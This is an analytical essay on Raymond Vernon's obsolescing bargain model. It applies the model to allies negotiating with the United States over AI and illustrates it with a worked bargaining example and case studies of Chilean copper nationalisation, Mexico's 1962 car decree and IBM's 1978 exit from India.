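# The obsolescing bargain model and allied leverage over a leader in AI

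## How a bargain over a foreign investment shifts once the money is spent

The obsolescing bargain model, which the economist Raymond Vernon set out in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, describes how bargaining power shifts from a company investing abroad to the host country's government. According to the model, the company's power is greatest before it has spent anything, because it can still take its money elsewhere. Once it has dug a mine, for example, it cannot move it, and the government can reopen the terms it offered at the start.

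In Vernon's model, the investor's power declines once the money is spent. People often remember the model the other way round, with the host (the country in which the company invests) strong at first and weaker later. Researchers who tested the model on manufacturing found that reverse pattern in some cases, but they reported it as evidence against the model.

Vernon was writing about raw materials, but allies of the United States now face a similar problem of timing over artificial intelligence. The United States is the AI leader, meaning that its companies and government control the strongest AI systems. An ally here means a friendly state that has no frontier AI of its own and wants to negotiate terms with the leader. It may have to commit money, land or policy early, then rely on whatever bargaining power it has left.

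### Vernon and the American multinationals

From 1965 Vernon coordinated Harvard University's Multinational Enterprise Project, a study of large American companies with operations abroad, and *Sovereignty at Bay* presented its main results. He wanted to explain why these companies were spreading and where they would come into conflict with governments. The management scholar Lorraine Eden, who later taught a course with him, summarizes his argument in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000). A multinational company seeks profit across the world and answers to its shareholders, while a state has much broader aims, governs only inside its own borders and answers to its citizens. Vernon thought both were legitimate and friction between them was unavoidable, and he wanted international rules to manage it.

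Many readers took the title of Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* to mean that corporations were defeating states, which he had not argued. In *Sovereignty at Bay ten years after* (1981), he complained that practically everyone remembered the title but "scarcely anyone" remembered the contents.

Eden's *Introduction* (1991) to a set of anniversary essays names the obsolescing bargain as one of three ideas that made Vernon's book influential among students of international relations. *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining* (Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula, 2024) traces the idea to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who in 1969, before Vernon's book, had described a foreign company and its host as a single buyer and a single seller whose relative power changes over time. Vernon's version was timely because a wave of governments took over foreign-owned companies in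 the early 1970s, including Chile's copper mines, and scholars used the model to explain the takeovers.

### The steps of the model

Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that before a company invests, its capital is mobile. The company can choose among several countries, or it has skills that the host lacks, such as the ability to mine ore, so the host offers generous terms. In 1997, for example, Mongolia passed a very liberal minerals law, and its initial agreement with the mining company Centerra Gold exempted the company from income tax for ten years.

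Once the company builds, its investment becomes a sunk commitment, meaning spending, facilities or concessions that a party cannot recover or move if the deal breaks down. The host can then treat the assets as hostages, since the company will put up with a lot to avoid losing them.

While the company operates, local people learn the business and local competitors appear, so the host can more easily imagine doing without the foreigner. The host also grows less happy with the deal, especially if the project turns out far more profitable than anyone expected and the profits visibly leave the country. Once the host thinks the company costs it more than it brings, it asks for more. It may raise taxes, impose new conditions or, in the extreme case, take the assets outright. Mongolia, for example, introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006, during a boom in resource prices. An obsolescing bargain,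 then, is an agreement whose terms one side can reopen because the other has made a commitment it cannot take back.

Vernon's account assumes that the two sides want different things but both gain from a deal, so they bargain over how to divide the gains. It also assumes that the company starts out stronger. This is often the case when a poor country has an undeveloped ore body, but the model's logic does not require it.

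By the early 2000s most scholars of international business had given up on the model. According to Eden and colleagues, they did so because companies in many case studies kept their bargaining power and the deals seldom obsolesced, and because most governments had stopped screening foreign investors and started courting them. Eden and colleagues proposed keeping the core of the model, in which results depend on each side's goals, resources and constraints, and dropping the assumption that power must drift towards the host. The original model then becomes a rare special case, which seems the right way to treat it. Simple arithmetic shows why power can drift either way.

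### A worked example

Suppose an investor can spend 100 on a plant that will earn 200, which it must split with the host country. The split depends on each side's fallback, meaning what it would have without an agreement. Before spending the money, the investor could put its 100 into a project in another country and get 120. Without this investor, the host would have nothing.

Economists often settle such a problem with a rule that John Nash published in 1950. As Bhaumik and colleagues explain it, each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains. The rule picks the payoffs X₁ and X₂ that maximize (X₁ − D₁)(X₂ − D₂), where D₁ and D₂ are the fallbacks. With a fixed 200 to share, this product is largest when both sides gain equally over their fallbacks, so the investor gets D₁ + (200 − D₁ − D₂)/2, or 100 + (D₁ − D₂)/2. Only the gap between the two fallbacks matters, so the investor loses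 as much when the host's fallback improves by 10 as when its own worsens by 10.

At entry, the investor would get 120 without a deal and the host would get 0. Cooperation adds 80, which they split equally, so the investor gets 160 and the host 40.

Once the plant is built, the host asks for new talks. If they fail, the host can take the plant and run it alone, less well than the investor would, making 150 and paying 30 in compensation. The investor's fallback has therefore dropped to 30 and the host's has risen to 120. Cooperation adds only 50, which they split evenly, so the host gets 145 and the investor gets back 55 of the 100 it put in.

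An investor who expected this would not have built the plant, because 55 is less than the 120 available elsewhere, and the host would have received nothing instead of 40. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It harms the host as well as the investor, so a host has good reason to limit its own power to change the deal later. A firm promise to pay at least 95 in compensation would be enough here, since the investor would then get at least 120 from any later talks.

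A host government's promise is hard to make binding. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) reviews the usual safeguards in mining and oil. Companies ask for stability clauses, which freeze taxes and other rules, typically for 20 to 60 years. They can put the contract under the law of New York or London, but no court there can impose a substantial penalty on a sovereign state. Joint ownership does not help either, because the host can still threaten to withdraw the right to operate unless it gets a larger shareholding. Investment treaties between governments work better, though they have not prevented expropriations. A government that breaks its word does lose some of its reputation, and a careful estimate of its fallback would subtract that loss.

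The result reverses if the fallbacks change. Suppose that the finished plant is worthless without parts that only the investor makes. If talks fail, the plant closes and the host loses 80 through lost jobs. The investor loses the plant too, but it keeps its parts business and engineers and could earn 60 with them elsewhere. Cooperation produces 200, which is 220 more than the two fallbacks combined. Each side gets its fallback plus half of that gain, so the investor gets 170 and the host gets 30. The investor's share is now larger than it was before it spent the money.

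| Situation | Investor's fallback | Host's fallback | What cooperation adds | Investor gets | Host gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 120 | 0 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| Plant built, host can run it alone | 30 | 120 | 50 | 55 | 145 |
| Plant built, useless without the investor's parts | 60 | −80 | 220 | 170 | 30 |

In both of the lower rows, the investor has already sunk its money. The rows differ in continuing supply, which is something one side must keep delivering, such as parts, upgrades or new models, for the deal to keep its value. Eden and colleagues describe continuing supply as one of a company's main defences, since a host that still wants the next round of technology has a reason not to reopen the old bargain. In the third row, the host is also more committed than it looks, because its workers have built their lives around a plant that it cannot operate.

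The even split is a convention, and a more patient or skilful negotiator might get more than half. Older versions of the bargaining model gave one side a number for its power and set both fallbacks to zero. An advantage of using fallbacks is that an outsider can at least try to estimate them. In real disputes the two sides often disagree about what the fallbacks are, and some negotiations break down because one side has misjudged the other's fallback.

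### Two ways of losing bargaining power

The investor in the second row gets 105 less than in its entry deal. If the host had learned nothing and could do nothing with the plant, and the investor could recover only 30, the investor would get 115 and the host 85. So 45 of the 105 is decline by commitment, the loss of leverage that a party's own sunk commitment causes. The remaining 60 arises because the host has acquired the skill to run the plant the investor supplied.

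Leverage can also fall when a party has committed nothing. If a second company offers the host 40 the day before building starts, the host's fallback rises from 0 to 40 and the split moves from 160–40 to 140–60. The first investor is 20 worse off before spending anything. This is decline by growth, in which a party loses leverage because the other side has grown stronger or found substitutes, whatever the party itself has done.

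Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal model both kinds, though not under these names. In their account of growth, the company receives a share P of R, the income a mine yields above its costs. A bigger share gives the company more reason to explore and invest, so R rises with P, but by less and less. The host keeps (1 − P) × R and picks the P that makes this largest. As the host develops, it needs the company's skills less, and the best P falls. A share that was right when the contract began will therefore look too generous later, even if nobody has behaved badly, and a contract that fixes the share for decades becomes harder for the host to accept each year. This result doesn't depend on sunk costs, which enter in their analysis of bargaining, where the company's fallback falls and the host's rises as soon as the investment is made.

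The two kinds of decline call for different remedies. A party that fears decline by commitment can commit in stages, hold something back, or get binding terms before it spends. These measures won't stop the other side from training engineers or finding another supplier. Against decline by growth, a party can try to stay ahead, or it can use its leverage early and lock in what it wins, though locking in gains is difficult when no court can enforce the promises. Vernon's model is mostly about decline by commitment, which local learning speeds up, so a critic who shows that a company lost its position to local rivals has not necessarily shown that the bargain obsolesced in Vernon's sense.

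### What to ask of a case

Applying the model to a particular bargain requires knowing what each side has spent and cannot recover, who depends on continuing supply, and how each side's alternatives to a deal are changing.

Money spent on a pipeline is sunk because the pipeline can't be moved, whereas a company can use ships bought for one project somewhere else. Host governments also make sunk investments, such as building a port and a power line for one customer or spending political capital on an unpopular tax break. Some commitments involve no money. If a state closes its own research programme because a partner has promised to share results, it may need years to undo that concession, which should be counted alongside physical investments.

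Continuing supply protects a supplier only if the other side cannot quickly get the same thing elsewhere. The protection is strongest at a chokepoint, an input with one or very few suppliers and no quick substitute. Spare parts that any workshop can copy give little protection. Dependence may also be mutual, since a supplier with one large customer needs that customer's orders.

Each side's fallback can improve or worsen over time, which affects whether it should hurry to sign. In the example with the rival company, the investor would have done better to sign a week earlier. A party whose fallback is improving gains by waiting and has reason to prefer a short contract or a review date. The other side will want to sign now, for as long a term as possible. A party's haste is therefore some evidence of how it expects the fallbacks to change, though a minister may be hurrying only because an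 election is near.

### From companies and hosts to allies and a leader

The model does not carry over directly to an ally bargaining with the AI leader. Vernon's model depended on the difference between a company, which could leave, and a state, which could not leave but made the laws. An ally and the United States are both states. Neither can move, and each can tax, license or seize only what lies on its own territory. Which of them can hold an investment hostage therefore depends on where the factory or data centre stands.

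States also bargain over several things at once. If an ally hosts American troops or sells most of its exports to the United States, those ties may become part of the negotiation when it asks for better terms on AI, and its fallback if talks fail includes whatever might happen to them. Governments also judge gains differently from companies. Bhaumik and colleagues model a government as weighing its citizens' welfare against the private benefits of its rulers, with weights that differ from state to state, so a deal that looks poor for a country may suit its leaders very well.

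Foreign investment involves companies as well as the home and host governments. Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, described the resulting diplomacy as triangular, with bargains between states, between firms, and between states and firms; Eden summarises her argument in *Thinking Globally Acting Locally*. Other scholars describe two levels, in which the home and host governments first settle the rules and a company then negotiates its own project within them. A company and its home government may therefore be in quite different positions over the same asset. If an American firm builds a data centre in an allied country, the firm has sunk its money, but the American government has sunk little or nothing. If that government controls exports of the chips inside, it can still refuse the next shipment, so the ally may gain leverage over the firm but none over the American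 government.

The last complication is that the ally can occupy any of four positions, not just the host's, and Vernon's logic has different implications for each.

An ally is the investor when its companies put capital or know-how into the leader's territory, for instance by building a chip factory in Arizona. Vernon's model fits this case most directly, with the ally in place of the American company. The ally's leverage should be greatest before construction and decline afterwards, unless the factory keeps needing engineers and new techniques from home. The ally may also start from a weaker position than a mining company in a poor country, because an investor with poor alternatives cannot demand much at entry. Bhaumik and colleagues note that the German carmaker Daimler, for example, has few comparable alternatives to the American and Chinese markets because of their size.

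When American companies build data centres in an ally's territory, the ally is the host. Under the simple version of the model, the ally gains leverage once the data centres are built. But a data centre provides compute, the specialised chips and surrounding facilities used to train and run AI systems, and it loses value if newer chips and models stop arriving. If only the leader supplies these, the ally's position is closer to the third row of the table than to the second. The ally may also have made large sunk investments of its own in electricity and land.

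An ally that sells the leader an input it needs, as the Netherlands does with the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, is a supplier and may have no assets on American soil to seize. Its leverage depends on continuing supply, and the main danger to that leverage is decline by growth, as customers look for substitutes. It can still suffer decline by commitment if it makes a concession it cannot easily take back, such as giving up another market at the leader's request.

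In the remaining role, the ally is a customer that buys access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. The seller needs to sink almost no money in the ally's territory, while the ally's ministries and companies rebuild their work around a system that someone else can alter, reprice or withdraw. Vernon's model then applies to the buyer, whose bargaining power is greatest before it relies on the product. Its power after that will depend largely on whether a rival model, or one it can run on its own machines, would do the job nearly as well.

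## Chilean copper: two American companies and one nationalisation

American investors opened Chile's large copper mines early in the twentieth century, and by the end of the 1920s two companies controlled almost all of the country's output. Kennecott owned El Teniente, an underground mine that dates from 1904. Anaconda owned Chuquicamata, an open pit begun in 1912, and Potrerillos, begun in 1920. Chile taxed the companies lightly at first. Its first general income tax, in 1924, took 5% of mining profits.

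### Rising taxes and growing expertise

Chile tightened the companies' terms once the mines were running and the country had come to depend on them. In 1939 the government added a 15% tax to pay for industrial development, and by 1954 taxes took more than 70% of the mines' gross profits. Chileans also had a grievance about prices. From 1940 the US government fixed the American price of copper at 12 cents a pound, and Chilean copper fetched 11.5 cents. Edwards (2025) recounts in *Expropriation Without Compensation* that the price controls lasted until 1950 and kept the price well below the market price, which cut both Chile's tax revenue and the companies' profits.

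High taxes gave the companies little reason to expand, so in 1955 Chile replaced a flat 65% tax on profits with a sliding one. The rate started at 75% and fell in steps to 50% for a company that doubled its output. Vernon's model would predict this from a host country that wants new investment. Anaconda responded by opening a new mine, El Salvador. Kennecott made no large investment and was paying about 80% after Chile raised the rates again in 1960.

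Copper suits the model well. Mines and smelters cannot be moved, and the technology was mature enough for Chileans to learn on the job. The state also built up expertise through a Copper Department, set up in 1955, and a geological institute. Refined copper is a standard product with a public price on the London Metal Exchange, so a state company can sell it without a brand or a patent. But selling it was still difficult. When Chile's central bank took over copper sales in 1952, it knew little about demand, and many likely buyers already had ties to other producers. Chile gave up the experiment within three years.

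### Two sales, 1967 and 1969

Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat who became president in 1964, wanted the state to buy into the mines while the companies expanded them. Of the two companies, Anaconda had much more at stake. Kennecott had invested $53 million in Chile between 1945 and 1965 and got 13% of its earnings there, while Anaconda had invested $347 million and got 67%. These figures come from a blog post by Simpson (2011), *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses*, which appears to reproduce the research of the political scientist Theodore Moran. Scholars of foreign investment still discuss the case because of Moran's comparison of the two companies, which he developed in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975).

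Kennecott's managers expected to lose the El Teniente mine. Robert Haldeman, who ran the Chilean business, recalled that he had believed since the mid-1950s that nationalisation was only a question of time. But El Teniente needed a large investment just to maintain its output, and the company surprised Frei's negotiators by offering them a 51% share in the mine.

According to Simpson, Kennecott put no new money of its own into the expansion. It sold the 51% for $80 million and lent that sum to the new joint company. The Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, supplied $110 million and Chile's Copper Corporation $24 million. Another $45 million came from Italian-led and Japanese-led groups of lenders, who bought the right to collect payment on future copper sales to Europe and Asia. The US aid agency insured Kennecott's loan against expropriation. Chile guaranteed that loan and the Export-Import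 Bank's under New York law. Haldeman said he wanted to make it impossible to expropriate Kennecott "without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

The terms were good for Kennecott even if Chile never seized the mine. The company continued to manage it, the two sides revalued the property from about $72 million to $285 million, and the tax rate fell from over 80% to 44%. If the mine had been earning 100 before tax, Kennecott would have kept 20 as sole owner at an 80% tax rate. If the expansion raised pre-tax profits by half, to 150, a 44% tax would leave 84, and Kennecott's 49% share would be about 41, roughly double its income before it sold the other 51%.

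Anaconda refused to sell in 1967. Two years later, with the Chilean left demanding outright expropriation, it agreed to sell 51% of Chuquicamata and El Salvador, which TIME's *Chile* (1969) described as the source of half its earnings. The price was $197 million, which also covered a quarter of a new mine called Exótica. Chile paid in bonds issued by its state development agency, so Anaconda depended for payment on the same government that could take its remaining share of the mines.

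### The takeover of 1971

Salvador Allende, a Marxist who had promised to nationalise the mines, became president in November 1970. He did so by constitutional amendment because this would cancel the contracts of 1967 and 1969, and Congress passed the amendment unanimously in July 1971. It based compensation on book value, minus any "excessive profits" since 1955. Allende counted annual profits above 12% of book value as excessive. After this deduction and some smaller ones, the state's auditors found that the three big mines owed Chile about $390 million. Only Exótica and Andina, a new mine in which a third American company, Cerro, held 70%, were owed compensation.

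Edwards finds serious faults in Chile's calculation of excessive profits. Officials divided Kennecott's later profits by the book value from before the 1967 revaluation, which gave a return as high as 205% in a single year. Kennecott complained that Chile had deducted $410 million for excessive profits on a mine that had brought the company $253 million in total.

Edwards also argues that part of the high return in Chile was payment for the risk of seizure. Suppose an investor can earn 11.6% elsewhere, which was Kennecott's worldwide average, and sees a 10% chance that Chile will take the asset and pay half its value. The expected loss is 5%, so the Chilean return r must satisfy 0.95 × (1 + r) = 1.116, which makes r about 17.5%. (Edwards gives 22%, but his formula gives 17.5%.) El Teniente's average return, which he recalculates at 32%, was still well above this, so the Chilean complaint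 had some merit. But a host that treats the whole gap between 11.6% and 32% as excess also confiscates the premium that persuaded the investor to come.

### What each company recovered

Eden and colleagues give the usual version of Moran's finding, in which Kennecott's alliances won it nearly full compensation and Anaconda got none. They cite a study from 1973, before either company had reached a settlement. At that point Kennecott had its loan. Chile kept paying the instalments after the takeover, and American insurance covered them, whereas Chile stopped paying Anaconda's bonds at the end of 1971. The insured sum was larger than the book value of Kennecott's entire Chilean business before 1967, so "nearly full" is fair when measured against that value, but hard to defend when measured against the $285 million that both sides had agreed on.

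In September 1973, General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende. The new military government wanted good relations with the United States and settled with the companies in 1974. Anaconda received $253 million of the $325 million it had claimed, and Kennecott received $68 million of its $276 million claim. Fortin, in *The Copper Policy of the Chilean Junta*, calculates that Anaconda received the full depreciated book value of its assets, while Kennecott received about half the minimum it had named in 1971.

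The two payments are not quite comparable, because Anaconda's also covered the unpaid bonds from 1969. Kennecott's settlement and its $80 million loan add up to about $150 million before interest. Anaconda, which supposedly got nothing, received a good deal more for its larger holdings.

| Year | Tax on profits | Chile's ownership | Payment to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 5% | None | None due |
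| 1955 | 75%, falling to 50% if output doubled | None | None due |
| 1960 | Base rate of 60% plus a surcharge; about 80% for Kennecott | None | None due |
| 1967 | 44% for Kennecott | 51% of El Teniente | $80 million, lent back to the mine |
| 1969 | Extra levies when copper prices were high | Also 51% of Chuquicamata and El Salvador | $197 million in bonds, including a quarter of Exótica |
| 1971 | Does not apply | All of the large mines | Nothing for the three big mines |
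| 1974 | Does not apply | All of the large mines | $253 million to Anaconda, $68 million to Kennecott |

Kennecott's allies made the seizure of its mine more awkward but did not prevent it, and Chile took the mine at the same time as Anaconda's. In September 1971 the US ambassador reminded Allende that American taxpayers would have to cover the insurance. The next evening Allende told his advisers that he would set the threshold for excessive profits at 12%, not the 10% that officials had calculated, as a gesture to the companies and the Nixon administration. The change was too small to produce any payment.

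Moran's comparison suggests to me that sunk assets give a host government something to seize, but third parties determine how much it suffers for doing so. Anaconda's late recovery fits this, as the junta paid to get American trade and credit. But the comparison can't show how much Kennecott's strategy achieved by itself, because Kennecott had large, cheap reserves at home and could treat Chile as a side business, and Edwards notes that Anaconda had also bought expropriation insurance.

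Third parties also have their own interests. A US law, the Hickenlooper amendment, required Washington to cut off aid to countries that expropriated without adequate compensation. Yet Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner* describes how the United States strained to avoid formally cutting off aid when Peru took over an American-owned oil company, the IPC. Kennecott's managers scorned firms that relied on the amendment, so they made sure American agencies had their own money at stake.

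### What the takeover cost Chile

On paper, Chile paid nothing for the rest of the mines, but it struggled to run them. Technicians left, and Chuquicamata had 39 strikes in 1971 and 46 in 1972. About 95% of imported spare parts came from the United States, and many were unavailable elsewhere, so even copper mining needed some continuing supply. The CIA estimated in a memorandum that if output stayed 20% below plan, Chile would lose money on the takeover after 1973 even without paying compensation. The strikes and departures were real, but the forecast deserves some suspicion because the agency was working against Allende.

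*Chile: the balanced view* records that by the end of 1971 American banks had also sharply cut their short-term loans to Chile, and the Export-Import Bank had put off all new lending there. It is hard to say how much of this was punishment for the copper decision, because President Nixon and the head of the CIA were already planning in September 1970 to keep Allende out of office, and Chile's worsening economy gave lenders an independent reason to leave. Edwards thinks that a sounder formula, even one that kept the excessive-profits deduction, would have given the companies between $85 million and $182 million for the three mines, and that paying something would have eased the quarrel. Two of Allende's senior aides wanted to pay something at the time.

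In the long run the mines did well under Codelco, the state company. Fortin reports average profits of about $380 million a year from 1976 to 1979, or 27% of invested capital, though he attributes part of this to falling real wages under the dictatorship. It is less clear whether Chile gained by owning the mines rather than taxing private owners. Over the following half-century, ownership brought the treasury more than taxation would have only at discount rates below about 11% a year, and this comparison leaves out the credit and investment Chile lost.

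### Ideology and copper prices

Sunk costs can't explain why the nationalisation came in 1971, because Chuquicamata had been just as immovable in 1920. By 1971, Chile's politics had changed, and so had its ability to run the mines. A sceptic could say that a Marxist president and a copper boom explain the nationalisation without Vernon's model, but Chile's greater ability to run the mines fits the model as decline by growth rather than decline by commitment.

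Copper prices mattered mostly before the takeover. The American price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 in 1969, which made Frei's deals look like giveaways. It then fell sharply in the second half of 1970, before Allende sent his amendment to Congress, so high prices alone don't explain when Chile nationalised. Norman Gall, writing in *Dissent*, reports Moran's view that Chile acted just as copper was going from scarce to abundant.

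Ideology explains what Chile paid for the mines better than it explains the takeover. Conservative senators also voted for nationalisation, though they asked for fair terms. Allende had promised in 1964 to pay for the mines. The deduction for past profits came later, and Faúndez calls it a decision without a strategy in *Una decisión sin estrategia*.

The best evidence for Vernon comes from the junta, which, unlike Allende, favoured free markets and foreign capital but still treated existing investments very differently from those it hoped to attract. It kept the mines that Allende had taken. Fortin suggests that nationalisation was too popular to reverse and that the officers considered copper strategic. But the junta offered new investors a tax rate of 49.5%, guaranteed for ten years, and in at least two contracts it extended the guarantee to thirty. Anaconda was among the companies that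 returned, paying $20 million for the rights to another deposit.

### How typical Chile was

Edwards cites a count of 16 mining expropriations worldwide between 1960 and 1969, so Chile's was not the first. Moran's *Nuevo trato a las materias primas* described how economic nationalism gave many raw-material producers the opportunity and the courage to expel foreign companies. Chile was less typical in refusing to pay and in running the mines successfully. Edwards counts its refusal among the earliest cases. The mining consultancy Plusmining considers Chile's state copper company, Codelco, an exception in *50 years since the nationalization of copper* (2021). State copper companies in Congo and Zambia contributed far less to their countries, and Peru later sold many of the mines it had nationalised, which suggests that a host's fallback after a seizure is often worse than it expects.

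Some resource companies held on to their bargains, and they attract less attention because nothing dramatic happened to them. In Chile, the foreign oil companies had to let a domestic firm, COPEC, into their cartel. Bucheli's *Multinational Corporations, Business Groups, and Economic Nationalism* finds that this helped them, because COPEC's ties to Chilean business groups protected them from hostile government action. Eden and colleagues report that foreign companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program, an attempt to take greater control of the country's oil industry, by enlisting the US government, cancelling new investments and moving their drilling rigs out of the country. Kennecott could also enlist the US government in Chile, but it could not move its El Teniente mine.

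## Car plants in Mexico and computers in India: when the investor holds the technology

Chile could run El Teniente without Kennecott because copper mining changes slowly and Chileans had learned it on the job. The knowledge that car and computer makers bring is harder to learn and goes out of date faster, and from the late 1970s several scholars tested Vernon's model on these industries. Two of the best-known studies reached opposite results. Mexico bargained best with foreign car makers before they built their factories and lost ground afterwards, whereas India got little from foreign computer companies in the 1960s and much more a decade later.

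### Mexico's car decree of 1962

When Adolfo López Mateos became president of Mexico in December 1958, the country assembled cars but did not make them. Of the eleven firms with assembly plants, three sold about three-quarters of all cars: Ford, General Motors and Fábricas Auto-Mex, a Mexican firm that assembled Chryslers. Mexico had grown fast for two decades by producing consumer goods it used to import, and officials feared it was running out of imports that were easy to replace. Cars were an obvious next step, since a car factory buys steel, glass, paint and machine tools from other local firms.

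Bennett and Sharpe (1979), in *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power*, reconstructed what followed, largely from interviews with car executives and Mexican officials. In 1960 a committee led by the state development bank recommended admitting only three to five car makers. Cars become much cheaper to make as a factory's output grows, and the whole Mexican market was only 65,000 cars and trucks in 1962. Divided equally, that was 13,000 vehicles each for five firms, or 6,500 each for ten. The committee thought Brazil and Argentina had made a mistake by letting in eleven and twenty-one manufacturers, respectively.

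The committee wrote its proposals without much consultation with the companies, so the bargaining came afterwards. The government issued its decree in August 1962.

| Proposal of 1960 | Did it become a rule? |
|---|---|
| At least 60% of each car's direct cost to come from Mexico | Yes |
| Car makers to do only engine machining and final assembly, leaving other parts to suppliers | Yes, though some firms later got exemptions |
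| Majority Mexican ownership of parts suppliers | Yes |
| Majority Mexican ownership of car makers | No |
| Fewer makes and models, less frequent model changes, standard parts | No |
| Three to five car makers | No; ten of eighteen applicants won approval |

The 60% rule required far more investment than the assembly plants had, yet the companies hardly fought it. The big car makers had begun to compete with each other across Latin America, and none wanted to leave Mexico to a rival. Ford said early on that it would build there under the right conditions, and the others quickly followed. Their rivalry made control over access to the Mexican market the government's strongest source of leverage, at a time when no company had yet paid for a full factory.

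The companies fought much harder against the limit on numbers, because each feared exclusion. The US ambassador told the industry minister that the State Department would look unfavourably on shutting out the American firms, and other officials heard that Washington would see it as a "not very friendly act". Mexico had reason to worry, because it had just refused to support US trade sanctions against Cuba and about $200 million of capital had left the country in 1960 and 1961. Japan bought about 70% of Mexico's cotton exports, and cotton earned more than a fifth of Mexico's foreign currency. The Japanese government threatened to buy less unless Mexico admitted Nissan, and Mexico approved the company two years after the legal deadline. Once Mexico had accepted wholly foreign-owned firms, it found Mexican-owned applicants hard to turn away.

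Bennett and Sharpe think the government had more power than it used. It could have played the three American firms off against each other, or accepted more firms in return for a limit on models. Some finance ministry officials thought Japan was bluffing, because its textile mills could not easily replace Mexico's long-fibred cotton. But the finance ministry was quarrelling with the industry ministry, which ran car policy, over who controlled imports. The heads of the industry ministry needed a good record to win their next posts, so they preferred to compromise rather than risk using the government's full power. At crucial moments the president also let them know that they should ease up on the foreign companies.

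### After the factories opened

Once the factories were running, Bennett and Sharpe argue, power shifted towards the companies. A car plant has far more ties to the local economy than a copper mine does, through its suppliers, dealers, workers and customers, who will complain if the government puts the plant at risk. The government also could not credibly threaten to seize the plants, because the technology still came from abroad. This was decline by commitment, with the host as the committed party. Mexico was in the host's position in the third row of the earlier worked example, and an ally whose ministries have rebuilt their work around a foreign AI model could find itself there too.

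Ownership also moved towards the foreign companies. When the ten firms won approval, Mexicans held the majority in seven of them. Three of the seven had closed by 1969. Volkswagen and Chrysler bought out their Mexican partners, and by 1978 only two firms still had Mexican majorities, both held by the state. The government had hoped that competition would reduce the number of firms, but as the committee had predicted in 1960, the foreign subsidiaries could survive losses in Mexico on their parents' profits elsewhere.

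The Mexican case supports the argument imperfectly. Ford had assembled cars in Mexico since 1926 and General Motors since 1937, so the talks before the decree were not a true first entry for the strongest companies. These companies warned that excluding them would ruin dealers and leave car owners without spare parts. According to Bennett and Sharpe, though, the dealers and suppliers were weak and disorganised, and help from the US government mattered much more. The round of talks that Bennett and Sharpe studied most closely therefore offers little direct evidence of the local ties that they expected to protect the companies later.

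Mexico also kept some of its power after 1962. *Transnational Corporations, Export Promotion Policies, and U.S.-Mexican Automotive Trade* describes how the government began requiring car firms in 1969 to match their imports of components with exports, and raised the requirement sharply in 1977. As Vernon would expect, the state could still make new demands on companies that had already invested. It had more trouble enforcing them. Bennett and Sharpe's *Transnational Corporations and the Political Economy of Export Promotion* (1979) notes that it was difficult to impose sanctions on companies that resisted, and that a parent company's demand for parts from its own subsidiaries does not adjust easily. Mexico had also lost the chance to choose how many firms it would have and who would own them, its main concerns in 1960.

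### IBM's departure from India

IBM, the world's leading computer maker, began operating in India in 1952. It leased data-processing machines, ran service bureaus and made punch cards. Negandhi and Palia (1987), in *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development*, report that IBM held 70% of the Indian office-machine market by the early 1970s, although India provided only 0.07% of IBM's net income. Most of the computers it installed were 1401s, an old model that it imported second-hand, reconditioned in Bombay and leased at its standard worldwide rates. Indian officials complained that the country was paying full price for outdated technology.

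In 1966 and 1968, the Indian government asked IBM to share ownership of its Indian business with Indians. IBM answered that it needed central control of its international operations. In 1968 it said it would leave India rather than share ownership, and the government gave way. The only other foreign company then making and selling computers in India was a British one that became part of International Computers Limited (ICL) that year.

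India then put its demand into law through the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act, in force from January 1974. The act limited foreign ownership to 40% in trading companies and simple manufacturing, but allowed 51% for companies with mixed activities, 74% for those using sophisticated technology and 100% for pure exporters. India's central bank put IBM in the 40% group. In 1976 IBM offered to sell a majority of its data centres if it could keep full ownership of the business that supplied and serviced computers. The Long Revolution's *From the era of Nehru and Bhabha*, a blog post based on American embassy cables, reports that IBM also offered a computer science centre and a $6 million research grant. The government refused to make an exception, and in November 1977 IBM announced that it would leave. It stopped operating in India at the end of May 1978.

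India had made much the same demand in 1968, and IBM had given the same answer, so the difference was India's fallback. The political scientist Joseph Grieco interviewed people at IBM, its competitors and the new Indian computer firms. *Between dependency and autonomy* (Grieco 1982) attributes India's improved position to changes in computer technology and industry structure, combined with new institutions in India.

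By the 1970s IBM had stronger competitors, some of which would accept India's terms. ICL agreed to reduce its share to 40%, according to Dataquest's *1976-1985*, and the American company Burroughs had a joint venture with the Indian group Tata. Computers were also getting smaller and cheaper, first with minicomputers and then with microcomputers, so a new firm needed much less money to start making them. Dataquest records that Shiv Nadar left his employer in 1976 and, with six friends and 175,000 rupees in capital, started the company that became Hindustan Computers.

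India was most exposed over the machines IBM had already installed, because they still had to be maintained. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha (1977), the lower house of parliament, that about 750 clients rented IBM equipment and 168 had bought it. IBM agreed to hand over its spare parts, tools and test equipment to a state company, the Computer Maintenance Corporation, and 200 former IBM employees set up a firm that bought IBM's computing centres. IBM thus gave up the continuing supply that could have made its departure painful. The government told the Rajya Sabha (1977), the upper house, that there was no immediate replacement problem, although most of the IBM 1401 computers would need replacing within five years. The government was defending its own decision, but the machines were simple and old enough for Indian engineers to maintain.

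IBM lost leverage because India became better able to manage without it. The company had put little into India that it could not take out again, so the government had no large asset to threaten. But the small size of IBM's Indian business also kept India from winning the concession it wanted. The business did not justify changing a worldwide policy of full ownership, especially if other governments might then ask for the same. Ford and General Motors had resisted shared ownership in Mexico partly out of that fear. India's better alternatives did help it with ICL, which gave up majority ownership, something IBM refused to do.

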